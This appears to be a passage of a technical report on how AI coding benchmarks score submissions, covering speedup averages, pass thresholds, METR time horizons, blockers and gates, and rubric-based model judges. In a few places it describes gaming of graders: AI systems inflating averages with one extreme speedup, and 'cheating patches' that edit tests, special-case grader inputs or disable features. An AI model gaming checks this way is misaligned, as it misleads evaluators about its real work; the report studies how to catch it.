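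### When a few results dominate

Speedups have no upper limit, so one very large result can outweigh all the others. In system P's arithmetic mean, the third program supplies 16 of the 19 points. The geometric mean reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. If a submission makes one of five tests a thousand times as fast and leaves the others unchanged, the geometric mean is 4.0 and the harmonic mean is 1.25. *GSO* found AI systems making this kind of change, so it uses the harmonic mean of the speedups on the tests within each task.

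The harmonic mean has the opposite weakness. If P's first program became ten times slower instead of staying the same, P's harmonic mean would fall from 1.9 to 0.3. Liu and colleagues count any slowdown as a speedup of 1, and *AscendGYM* (2026), a benchmark for code that runs on Huawei's AI processors, keeps the original program if the system finds no improvement. Both rules are reasonable when users can test the new version and go back to the old one, but they hide slowdowns that users would install without noticing.

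A simple check is to remove the most influential tasks and see whether the ranking changes. Liu and colleagues removed four tasks, including one with speedups of around 30 times, and the order of the 16 systems hardly changed.

### Improvements that apply only to the measured case

The task with speedups of around 30 comes from HPCG, a standard test of supercomputers that solves a large system of equations step by step. In the benchmark's version, the equations have a regular structure that allows a direct solution. GPT-6 Astra's programs ran 29 to 37 times as fast as the original and gave correct answers on hidden inputs. Finding that structure takes skill, but doing so would not help a user whose equations are irregular.

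Fixed overhead can have a similar effect. One task runs a quantum-circuit simulator called QiboTN. In a test with small circuits, each run in a fresh process, loading software libraries took much of the time. One submission became more than nine times as fast, largely because it avoided loading libraries it didn't need. The same saving would hardly shorten a simulation that runs for hours.

The reverse happens when a benchmark times only one part of a program. If a system makes a component k times as fast, and that component originally took a share f of the running time, the whole program speeds up by

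$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

If a component takes 20% of a program's running time, speeding it up tenfold makes the whole program only 1.22 times as fast. Liu and colleagues therefore time the complete workflow, including saving and reloading data where the task requires it. They also tested whether the grader catches programs that skip required work, and it rejected all eight invalid programs they wrote for two of the tasks.

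Testing a program on hidden inputs of several sizes shows whether an improvement holds beyond the inputs the AI could see. Measuring other resources shows whether the improvement increases their use, since a program can often save time by storing more in memory. *SWE-Opt* (2026) records running time, peak memory and memory use over the whole run.

### FrontierSWE and contest problems

Some benchmarks combine optimisation with other kinds of work. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes 34 tasks, released in September 2026, that include rewriting the version-control tool git in the language Zig and training a weather-forecasting model. A system has up to 20 hours per task and makes five attempts, each scored from 0 to 100%. The headline result is the average over all attempts and tasks. Proximal, the company behind the benchmark, also lists the best and worst of the five on its leaderboard.

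The correctness check can be strict. In one task from the first version, described in Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub*, AI systems tried to speed up a layer of IBM's Granite language model. Before the grader measured speed, the new code had to reproduce the reference outputs and internal state on hidden inputs. Most failing systems understood the layer but couldn't make it both fast and numerically accurate. Only two attempts came close to the speed of a hidden version that engineers had optimised.

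Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives average scores on the second version of 57% for that model, 52% for Claude Opus 5, 48% for Claude Fable 5 and 32% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The median task score rose more than the average, from 41% for Fable 5 to 56% for Fable 5.1, so a few high scores had raised Fable 5's average more than they raised Fable 5.1's. Fable 5.1 failed outright on 5% of its attempts and scored above 80% on 38% of them.

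Programming contests allow AI systems to be scored against human contestants. *ALE-Bench* (2025) uses problems from the AtCoder Heuristic Contest, a Japanese competition in which no one knows the best possible answer and entrants compete for the highest score. According to *Evolving Excellence* (2025), the benchmark has 40 problems and converts a system's rank among the contestants into a performance rating between 200 and 3200. Ranks can be compared across problems whose scores use different units, but they depend on who entered. When contestants' scores are close, a tiny improvement can raise a system's rank by dozens of places.

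The contest AHC039 has become a popular test. The program must draw a polygon under certain constraints within two seconds, and its final score is the sum of its scores on 150 hidden cases. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), an AI system beat the first-place human solution. *KAPSO* (2026) warns against generalising from this contest, because an earlier AI system that scored very well on it did not do consistently well on similar ones.

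### Choosing a pass mark for a speedup

Evaluators often convert a continuous result into success or failure, even though a cutoff discards information. A statement such as "at least twice as fast on half of the tasks" is easy to understand, and no single result can dominate it. KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics processors, popularised a measure called fast_p, the share of tasks with a correct program more than p times as fast as the original. *GSO* counts a task as solved if the AI system's code reaches at least 95% of the speed of the human's code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) notes that in 2025 AI systems solved fewer than 5% of GSO's 102 tasks.

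The choice of threshold can reverse a ranking. In Liu and colleagues' results, GPT-6.1 Terra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both saved an average of 37.9%. Terra led by 24 tasks to 20 at a speedup threshold of 1.25, but DeepSeek led by 11 to 8 at a threshold of 2.

### How METR converts continuous scores

A cutoff also has a role in one of the best-known measures of AI progress. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person needs. If t is that time, the model for the chance of success is

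$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success becomes less likely on longer tasks. At t = h, the chance is 50%.

METR fits this curve to the share of a system's attempts that succeed on each task, so every attempt must first count as a success or a failure. The calculation would also work with average scores between 0 and 1, but a system could average 0.5 on a task without ever finishing it. Measuring how long a task takes humans also requires deciding when the task is done.

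Kwa and colleagues set the pass threshold in two ways. On HCAST, a set of software tasks, people work towards a target score, and METR records how long they take. One task is to make a trading simulation run 30 times as fast, so a speedup of 29 would count as a failure. On RE-Bench, they fix the time at eight hours and use the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours as the threshold. If those scores are spread evenly around the average, about half of those people would fail.

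When a system's scores are close to the pass threshold, its pass rate depends heavily on where the threshold is set. Suppose its scores on one task are normally distributed with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.10. It would pass in 16% of attempts with a threshold of 1.0 and in 69% with one of 0.85.

A few such tasks can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. In a March 2026 analysis, METR reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the full set of about 230 tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench. On four of its five tasks, the average success rate rose from 25% for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 97% for Opus 4.6. METR regards the high scores as legitimate. The success rates don't show whether the underlying results improved a lot or just enough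 to reach the passing threshold.

A model's time horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the added successes made the curve steeper and moved its 50% point to shorter tasks. Other reasonable curves lower the time horizons of recent models by up to 35%. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

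Some conclusions stay the same after these changes. Kwa and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 model was above the long-term trend, and it remained above it when they used continuous scores. But the method needs tasks long enough to challenge the systems. Since May 2026, METR has warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

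## Combining hard requirements with weighted criteria

In the compression example, Program E scored 67% although nobody could use it to restore a file. An average lets good work on some criteria make up for failure on others. That is reasonable for qualities a user would trade against each other, such as better tests for slightly untidier code, but not for a feature the user can't do without. An evaluator can combine both kinds of criterion in one score by weighting the qualities and applying a separate rule to the requirements.

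### Three scoring rules

The simplest rule is a plain weighted sum. Each criterion i has a weight w and a result c, which is 1 if the submission meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't (or a value in between, for criteria with levels). The weights add up to 1, and the score is

$$S = \sum_i w_i c_i$$

An evaluator can also mark some criteria as blockers, which limit the score when they fail, whatever else the submission achieves. Under a cap rule, a submission that fails a blocker can score at most κ:

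$$s = \begin{cases} \min(S, \kappa) & \text{if a blocker fails} \\ S & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Under a zero rule, it scores nothing:

$$s = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if a blocker fails} \\ S & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Gates work with either rule, and a failed gate still sets the score to 0.

A large negative weight cannot replace a blocker, because a submission can earn the lost points back elsewhere. *DeliverBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on multi-stage professional projects, uses whole-number weights from -10 to 10, and criteria with negative weights subtract points. For faults that points earned elsewhere should not offset, the benchmark has separate "fatal gates" with a weight of zero.

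### The four patches under each rule

The log-filter task from the start of the report can have four weighted criteria: the core filter works (0.5), it handles time zones (0.2), the patch includes adequate tests of its own (0.15), and the new code avoids duplication (0.15). Handling time zones is a blocker with a cap of 0.60, and passing the regression tests is a gate. Suppose patches A, B and C all include adequate tests.

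| Patch | Core filter | Time zones | Own tests | No duplication | Plain sum | Cap rule | Zero rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clean code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: duplicates 300 lines | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| C: mishandles time zones | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| D: changes nothing | No | No | No | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four patches pass the gate. A fifth patch that met every weighted criterion but broke an existing feature would score 1 by the plain sum and 0 with the gate.

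Under the plain sum, B leads C by only 0.05, the difference between the weights for time zones and duplication. If those weights were 0.15 and 0.20, C would come first. With the cap, C stays behind B under either set of weights.

Patch D contains no duplicated lines, so a careless check would give it 0.15 for doing nothing. The criterion has to apply only to new code that implements the filter, and D has none. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for software documentation, handles the same problem by counting a prohibition in the score only when the patch violates it. The problem is also a reason to make the regression tests a gate, since the unchanged tool already passes them and would earn credit if they were weighted.

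### What a plain sum can let through

Villmow (2026), in *Taming Scylla*, describes a framework for comparing ways of setting up a coding agent. Model judges score each result by a plain sum with fixed weights, and 0.60 is the pass mark:

| Category | Weight |
|---|---|
| Functional correctness | 0.35 |
| Code quality | 0.20 |
| Overall quality | 0.20 |
| Proportionality (no unnecessary files or code) | 0.15 |
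| Build and format checks | 0.10 |

A tidy program that did none of what the user asked could in principle score 0.65 and pass. Its score would drop to 0.45 if the judge also gave it zero for overall quality, so the outcome depends on whether the judge deducts points for the same failure in a second category. If functional correctness were a blocker, the program would fail regardless of its other scores. Villmow's one reported test, a program that prints "Hello, World!", was too easy to expose the problem, and every setup scored above 0.94.

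Equal weights make it more likely that a wrong answer will outscore a right one. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France, where a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing outscores the right one. Overlapping criteria have a similar effect because they reward one property several times, as duplicate tests in a test suite do.

### Choosing between a cap and zero

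A rule that gives a response zero if it fails any mandatory criterion suits work in which one error makes the whole result worthless or harmful. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional knowledge work, uses this rule because a financial model with the wrong discount rate does damage however well written it is. A response that meets every mandatory criterion starts at 0.40 and can rise to 1.0 by meeting criteria that are good to have or ideal, so every acceptable response scores at least 0.40 above every unacceptable one.

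However, a zero rule gives no partial credit to submissions that fail a blocker. Patch C again scores the same as Patch D, and on hard tasks the floor effect returns. The average score is then

$$\bar{s} = \text{pass rate} \times \text{average score of passing submissions}$$

where passing means meeting every blocker. If the pass rate is near zero, so is the score.

The two rules can also rank systems differently. Suppose system X completes 50 of 100 tasks perfectly and does nothing on the rest. System Y completes 40 perfectly and fails one blocker on each of the other 60, where it earns the maximum of 0.60 under the cap rule. Y then leads by 0.76 to 0.50 under the cap rule, while X leads by 0.50 to 0.40 under the zero rule. A user who will repair the near misses should probably prefer Y, and one who will discard them should prefer X.

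Grading errors distort scores more under a zero rule. If the time-zone check wrongly fails Patch A, the patch loses 0.2 under the plain sum, 0.4 under the cap and its entire score under the zero rule. If there are ten blockers and each independently fails 2% of good submissions by mistake, 18% of flawless submissions would score zero. A blocker therefore needs a more reliable check than an ordinary criterion, which matters most when the check is a model judge.

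The level of the cap is also a choice. *DoGBench* limits a patch to 60 points out of 100 if it fails a top-priority requirement, and describes this figure as a policy that is not based on maintainers' editing time or acceptance decisions. A sensible cap is no higher than the score of the worst submission that the evaluator would still accept. In the log-filter task, a patch with a correct filter, no tests and duplicated code scores 0.70. Patch C would rank above it under a cap of 0.75, but ranks below it under a cap of 0.60. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026), which proposes a readiness score for AI agents, similarly sets its cap just below the score needed for a review.

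The readiness score also uses a weighted geometric mean instead of a weighted sum, which lowers the score when results are uneven. Equally weighted scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an arithmetic mean of 0.70 and a geometric mean of 0.62. The geometric mean suits broad categories with many levels. With yes/no criteria, a single 0 would make the whole score 0, so every criterion would act as a hard requirement unless the evaluator set a minimum value above zero.

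A cap hides some differences between failing submissions. If Patch C also duplicated 300 lines, its plain sum would drop from 0.80 to 0.65, but its capped score would stay at 0.60. Multiplying the sum by 0.6 after a failed blocker would instead give the two versions different scores, 0.48 and 0.39, both still below 0.60. It would also lower the scores of failing submissions whose sums are already below 0.60, which a cap doesn't change.

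### How ExpertCrowd-SWE builds its graders

ExpertCrowd-SWE, which Vrdoljak and colleagues published in November 2026, combines caps with gates. Its 100 tasks cover 87 open-source projects and 11 languages. An engineer who knows the codebase writes each ticket. The median ticket is 148 words long, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. The changes are unpublished, and 76 of the tasks remain private so that models can't learn them.

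The same engineer writes the grader, which has a median of ten weighted criteria across tasks. Blockers cap the score below 1, for example at 0.60. Fourteen tasks have gates, such as a requirement to leave the project's own tests unchanged.

To check the graders, Vrdoljak and colleagues use control patches, which are submissions whose correct result is known in advance:

| Control patch | Required result | Tasks |
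|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 1, with every criterion met | 100 |
| Unchanged code, and a comment-only change | 0, with every criterion unmet | 100 |
| A different valid solution | Pass | 35 |
| A cheating patch | Fail | 30 |
| A lazy or empty patch | Low score | 42 |

The cheating patches edit the tests, add special code for the grader's inputs, or disable the feature under test. Requiring the unchanged code to fail each criterion also catches mistakes like the unearned 0.15 for Patch D.

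The alternative valid solutions are the most direct check for false failures, but 65 tasks have none. A senior engineer reviewed every task, and the engineers who wrote the tasks ran each one five times with Claude Opus 5. They had to investigate any task on which the model scored 0%, because a broken grader also produces that score. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan to have an independent judge audit a sample of the graded runs and to publish how often the judge disagrees.

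A control patch for each blocker would be useful. Each patch should meet every criterion except its blocker, as Patch C does, and the grader should give it exactly the capped score.

### What partial credit added

Seven models attempted each task five times. One model had no valid run on one task, which leaves 3,495 scored runs:

| Model | Runs with full credit | Average score | Runs capped by a blocker | Runs zeroed by a gate | Points lost to both |
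|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.6% | 67.3% | 62 | 11 | 3.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.4% | 63.7% | 42 | 12 | 2.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.6% | 46.5% | 37 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.8% | 40.0% | 31 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 1.0% | 33.5% | 29 | 10 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.0% | 32.5% | 24 | 9 | 1.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.0% | 32.2% | 49 | 18 | 2.9 |

The last four models earned full credit on 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs, but their average scores, which include partial credit, range from 32.2% to 40.0%. Most of that range comes from Gemini, which scored 6.5 points higher than Qwen, with a paired interval of 3.0 to 11.0 points. Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok can't be separated from one another by their average scores.

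Vrdoljak and colleagues chose the final 100 tasks because they were difficult for current leading models. That choice causes much of the floor effect that partial credit overcomes.

Vrdoljak and colleagues also compare their results with DeepSWE, a pass/fail benchmark of 113 original tasks. Four of the models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and the top two in the table) are within 0.9 points of each other on DeepSWE but span 34.8 points on ExpertCrowd-SWE. They call the comparison indicative rather than controlled because the two benchmarks differ in their tasks, their scoring and the software around the models. Partial credit is probably not the main cause of the wider spread on ExpertCrowd-SWE, since the same four models are 23.6 points apart there on the share of runs with full credit, which is a pass/fail measure.

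Vrdoljak and colleagues discarded and repeated runs that reached the limit on steps or output, including 27 by Claude Opus 5.5 and 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash. This may have affected the top of the table. A user would probably see such a run as a failure, and if all of them had counted as zeros, Opus would have scored roughly 64%, level with GPT-6 Astra, and Gemini about 36%.

### Credit lost to blockers and gates

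Blockers lowered the scores of 274 runs (7.8%), and gates set the scores of 80 runs (2.3%) to zero. The strongest models generally lost the most points because they had more points to lose. By contrast, all eight of Gemini's zeroed runs would have scored about zero without the gates.

Without these rules, the first four places would stay the same but Grok would move from seventh to fifth, although Vrdoljak and colleagues write that the ranking would not change. Adding the lost points back gives Grok 35.1%, Qwen 34.7% and DeepSeek 33.6%. These three are too close to rank reliably with or without the rules, so the four groups that the benchmark can distinguish stay the same.

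Removing the rules changes scores only slightly because a cap leaves most of the credit in place. A rule that gave zero to any run that failed a blocker would have lowered scores much more. If the cap was 0.60 in a typical task, setting Claude Opus 5.5's 62 capped runs to zero would have taken about another 7 points off its score. Runs that failed a blocker but were already below the cap would also have lost their credit.

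A gate can decide the result of a whole task. On a ticket about users cancelling jobs in Asynq, a background job system, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 scored zero on every run, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%. Vrdoljak and colleagues present this as the clearest case of a gate catching behaviour that would pass ordinary tests. But when the strongest model scores zero on a task that a much weaker one mostly completes, a reviewer should check that the ticket or the codebase makes the requirement clear.

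### How FrontierCode grades a patch

FrontierCode uses the zero rule. Cognition, the company that sells the coding agent Devin, launched it in June 2026. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source maintainers built from 36 projects, spending over 40 hours on each. The aim is to measure whether a maintainer would merge the patch. The criteria cover six properties:

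| Property | How the grader checks it | Met when |
|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Runs hidden tests, which a language model may first adapt to the patch | All tests pass |
| No regressions | Runs a command | The command reports no error |
| Clean build and style checks | Runs a command | The command reports no error |
| Correct tests | Runs the patch's own tests on the original code | The tests fail |
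| Limited scope | Checks which files changed, by how much, and sometimes where within a file | The changes are within set limits |
| Code quality | A model judge compares the patch with a written criterion | The judge's score reaches a threshold |

Adapting the hidden tests addresses false failures that occur when a test expects a particular function name. The tests still run as ordinary code, but the verdict depends partly on how well the language model edited them.

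Running the patch's own tests on the original code shows whether they fail without the change. A new test can fail for a trivial reason, such as calling a function that doesn't exist yet, so a failure alone doesn't show that the test checks the function's behaviour.

The maintainer decides which criteria are blockers and sets the weights. Before release, the maintainer tries to get a passing score with a lazy or incorrect solution, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, much like the control patches in ExpertCrowd-SWE. Devin also looks for ways to exploit the grader. To calibrate the scale, the maintainer writes four solutions that should get different scores between 0 and 100%. These test the middle of the scale, which perfect and empty patches alone do not test.

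Some blockers concern the code's design rather than its behavior. In one C++ task, all warnings must go through a new helper, `LOG_WARNING`. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent the first line of a long warning through the helper and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. The printed text is identical, but the lines could end up in different places if someone later changed the helper. This fault alone reduces the score to zero. Another maintainer might have asked for a quick correction instead. Maintainers' judgments vary, and in METR's study they rejected 32% of patches that their own projects had once merged.

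### FrontierCode's pass rate and score

FrontierCode reports both a pass rate, the share of solutions that meet every blocker, and a score, which gives passing solutions the weighted sum of all their criteria. On the full set of tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 had a pass rate of 57.6% and a score of 53.8% (Cognition, 2026). If both figures come from the same runs, passing solutions earned 93% of the available credit on average. Failed blockers would then account for 42.4 of the 46.2 points lost, and imperfect quality among passing solutions for the other 3.8.

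Blockers can carry weight too, and every passing solution earns all of it, so passing solutions can score high even when their code has flaws. If blockers made up half the weight, for example, the passing solutions would have met 87% of the rest. An evaluator who wants to compare code quality should report scores on the non-blocker criteria separately, for passing solutions only.

At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, scoring 13.4% on Diamond (the 50 hardest tasks), 34.3% on Main (the 100 hardest) and 51.8% on all 150. GPT-5.5 came second on Diamond with 6.3%. Each larger set includes the smaller one, so these averages imply that Opus 4.8 scored about 55% on the middle 50 tasks and 87% on the easiest 50. The headline figure of 13.4% therefore depends heavily on the choice of tasks.

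Cognition runs each model five times at every reasoning setting and reports the setting with the highest average. Picking the best of several noisy averages raises scores slightly and favors models with more settings.

The launch post also describes FrontierCode's accuracy inconsistently. Its summary gives FrontierCode an 81% lower rate of false positives (false passes) than SWE-Bench Pro. Later, the post gives 81% as the reduction in all misclassifications, including false failures, relative to "other leading benchmarks". The same figure is unlikely to fit both claims. SWE-Bench Pro is also a weak baseline, since OpenAI estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Cognition keeps the FrontierCode tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't easily check either claim.

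### FrontierCode 2.0

Version 1.1 kept the zero rule and added a rule similar to a gate. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a run scores zero if the system consulted online sources that contain the solution, but other internet use is allowed.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced the current version on 27 October. This version also gives a failed submission a score of zero, but it has 43% more blockers, draws on 55% more projects and requires larger changes. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. If a ticket describes a bug in one part of the code and a closely related part has the same bug, a thorough patch fixes both.

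| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The gap between the best and worst of these models grew from 10.7 to 27.8 points. The tasks and the criteria changed together, so it is unclear which change widened the gap. Extra blockers alone can lower scores considerably under a zero rule. A system that meets each independent blocker 95% of the time passes 60% of tasks with ten blockers and 49% with 14.

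### Who publishes these benchmarks

Both benchmarks come from companies with products to sell. Cognition trains its own model, SWE-2, and its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) promotes the model as scoring within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1 at a much lower cost. On version 2.0, SWE-2 fell from third to sixth among the eight models in the table. Cognition published that result itself, which is some evidence that it reports results fairly. SWE-2 still led Kimi K3, the model it was built from, by about 6 points, so its gains from training did not disappear on the new tasks.

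ExpertCrowd-SWE was written entirely by people who work for Toptal, a company that supplies freelance engineers. Engineers from its network wrote the tasks, so Toptal benefits if readers conclude that good benchmarks need paid experts, though it has no model of its own in the ranking. Toptal has released 24 tasks with their graders and results, so other researchers can check that part of the benchmark.

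### Who sets the weights

The engineer who writes an ExpertCrowd-SWE or FrontierCode task also sets the weight of each criterion. That engineer knows the project best, but other experts don't always agree with an expert's weights. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compared the weights in 48 rubrics with a five-member panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. The average correlation was only 0.195. In 10 rubrics it was negative, meaning that criteria the panel rated less necessary tended to carry more weight.

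Reviewing the wording of criteria won't reveal misplaced weights. When the researchers deliberately moved weight to the wrong criteria, only one of their 17 automatic quality measures changed, and it was the only one calculated using the weights. A second expert could check for this problem with little effort by ranking the criteria without seeing the weights.

Another option is to base the weights on the priorities of several experts. *Trace2Eval* (2026) does this by rescaling experts' priorities into weights for the eleven dimensions on which it scores coding agents. Its researchers chose the dimensions by counting how often people mentioned each concern when explaining why they preferred one result to another, but they didn't use the counts as weights. A security hole may be mentioned rarely and still matter more than untidy formatting.

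A language model can set weights for many tasks at little cost. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a model writes a list of yes/no criteria for each task, usually 10 to 14, with whole-number weights that add up to 100. The model is instructed to give more weight to central behaviour that users can see, and no credit for plans or explanations. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), which predicts the outcomes of long coding runs, warns that a model's weights can overemphasise secondary behaviour. It adjusts the weights using pairs of earlier runs, so that the run with the better actual outcome also gets the higher weighted score.

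The quality of fitted weights depends on the outcomes used to fit them. If the outcome is a test result, the fit will give little weight to readability, which the tests don't measure. Maintainers' decisions to merge or refuse patches would be a better target for a score meant to predict acceptance, but estimating more than a few weights would take many reviewed patches.

### Testing whether rankings depend on the weights

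An evaluator who stores the result of every criterion can recalculate the scores with other weights, without running any system again. For groups of criteria such as behaviour, tests and code quality, the difference between systems X and Y under a plain sum is

$$S_X - S_Y = \sum_g w_g\,(x_g - y_g)$$

where x and y are the shares of group g that each system meets. If X is at least as good in every group, no choice of weights can put Y ahead. Otherwise, the useful number is the weight at which the order changes. Suppose X meets 80% of the behaviour criteria and 50% of the quality criteria, while Y meets 75% and 70%. X leads only if behaviour carries more than 80% of the weight. Readers can then decide whether they care that much about behaviour.

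*DSAEval* (2026), a benchmark of data-science agents, tests how much its ranking depends on its weights. It scores reasoning, code and final results, with default weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The researchers ranked the 13 agents under all 66 combinations of weights in steps of 0.1 and compared each ranking with the default one. The rank correlation never fell below 0.940. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first in 60 combinations, but MiMo-V2-Pro came first in the six that put the most weight on code. The correlation can therefore be high even when the top agent changes, and the top agent is often what readers care about most.

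The alternative weights should differ enough to be a real test. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) recalculated its scores with four other sets of weights, including one that gave more weight to criteria that better predicted whether experts accepted the work. The average scores moved by less than 1.5 points and the agents' order stayed the same. However, the paper compared only three agents, so the order had few chances to change.

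Small random changes to each task's weights are a weak test of whether a ranking depends on the weights, because their effects mostly cancel out over 100 tasks. Doubling the weight of every code-quality criterion at once is more likely to reveal any dependence.

Blockers need the same test: the evaluator can score the stored results by the plain sum, with the cap and with the zero rule, and see which systems change places. The evaluator can also turn blockers into ordinary criteria, one kind at a time. If a system leads only when a design preference such as the `LOG_WARNING` rule is a blocker, its lead depends on one maintainer's view of what should stop a merge.

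## Scoring code with a rubric and a model judge

Ordinary tests can't easily show whether a patch fixes the cause of a bug or only hides the symptom, or whether a page's layout makes sense. Answering these questions requires reading the code or looking at the page, and when there are thousands of submissions to grade, evaluators usually give that job to a model judge. *SaaSBench* (Ren, Zou and colleagues, 2026) has 5,370 checks across 30 tasks, each of which is to build a complete business web application. A model judge decides only the checks that ordinary code can't express.

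Other evaluators have a model judge grade the whole patch because they have no tests they can run. A company comparing AI systems on its own past tickets may find that the old code no longer builds or that no test covers the change.

### How a ticket becomes a score

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for such cases in which one model writes a rubric for each task and a second model grades patches against it. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues work for Faros AI, which sells this kind of evaluation.

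The writer is an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It reads the ticket and explores the project's code from just before the change, in a copy without version history, so it can't look up the fix there. It sees none of the patches it will help to grade, and the only thing it learns about the reference solution is its length. If the reference solution changes L lines, the agent aims for about

$$N = \min\left(60,\ \text{round}\left(8 + \frac{L}{12}\right)\right)$$

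criteria. The median rubric has 10. In a trial on 44 tasks, rubrics with an average of 23 criteria separated passing from failing patches no better than rubrics with 10.

The criteria fall into four groups: which files the patch changes, whether it does what the ticket requires, whether it leaves everything else intact, and how the new code should behave when it runs.

The judge receives only the ticket and the changed lines, so each criterion must be a single property that a reader can confirm from those. "Adds the missing error type to the existing handler" is suitable, but "The crash no longer happens" is not, because someone would have to run the code to check it.

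A criterion should also accept every correct solution, but it is hard to write one that does this and is easy to check. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the method, gives an example. A writer that had seen only the ticket asked for a change to the code that handles relational operators (such as "<"), while one that could read the project asked for a new method, `visit_Compare`, in a particular class. A judge can easily check the second criterion, but a correct fix elsewhere in the code would fail it. Gerek and colleagues therefore tell the writer to require a particular location only if the ticket does.

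The rubric writer gives each criterion a weight of 3 (must have), 2 (important) or 1 (nice to have). Before assigning a 3, it has to check whether a patch without the property could still be correct. Criteria that call for new tests or documentation should get no more than a 1.

The judge, GPT-5.4, answers yes or no to every criterion in a single call. It can't open the project or run anything, and it doesn't see the weights. The score is the total weight of the criteria that got a yes, divided by the total weight of all the criteria, with no blockers.

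### A rubric for one bug

In one task, a date field in the web framework Django crashes when a user enters an enormous year. Django already handles other invalid dates by returning the user's input as text. An AI system extended that handling to enormous years, while the reference solution returns the fixed text "0-0-0" for them. The rubric has nine criteria:

| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | AI patch | Reference solution |
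|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only the file that contains the date field | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Catches the error that enormous years cause | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Lets both kinds of error reach the existing fallback | 2 | Yes | No |
| Changes the code that builds the date | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| An enormous year no longer causes a crash | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Other invalid dates still give the fallback text | 3 | Yes | Yes |
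| Doesn't weaken existing tests | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Returns the fallback text for an enormous year | 3 | Yes | No |
| Valid dates still work | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | 22 | 22/22 = 1 | 17/22 = 0.77 |

The AI patch fails the benchmark's tests, which require "0-0-0", a value that is not in the ticket. None of the fifteen systems in the study passed the tests, but the rubric gives credit to the thirteen that extended the existing handling in this way.

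However, the rubric has a similar flaw in the other direction. The ticket only reports a crash, but two criteria require the existing fallback text, so the reference solution loses 5 of its 22 points for returning something else.

### Yes/no criteria, graded scales and overall marks

With a yes/no criterion, the judge must either pass or fail work that is half right. Patch C, the log filter that mishandles time zones, scored 0.80 as a plain sum because it earned nothing for the time-zone criterion. A judge using a scale of 0, 1 and 2 might give it a 1 on that criterion for handling local times correctly, which would raise the score to 0.90. Splitting the criterion in two would have much the same effect.

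In *Trace2Eval*, a judge grades each piece of work from 0 to 2 on eleven dimensions, which are the same for all 129 tasks. A written description, called an anchor, defines each grade. In one task, a workflow tool had only a placeholder where its pages should have been, and got 0 for interaction. The tool got 2 after the system added forms and navigation. A shopping site whose pages still called the wrong addresses on its server got 1 for code execution.

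If w is the weight of a dimension and μ its average grade over three separate gradings, the score is

$$s = \frac{\sum_d w_d\,\mu_d/2}{\sum_d w_d}$$

Accuracy makes up 50% of the score, code quality 35% and user experience 15%. Code execution alone makes up 20%, so a drop in its grade from 2 to 1 lowers the score by 10 points out of 100. The formula counts a 1 as exactly half of a 2, an assumption that yes/no criteria avoid.

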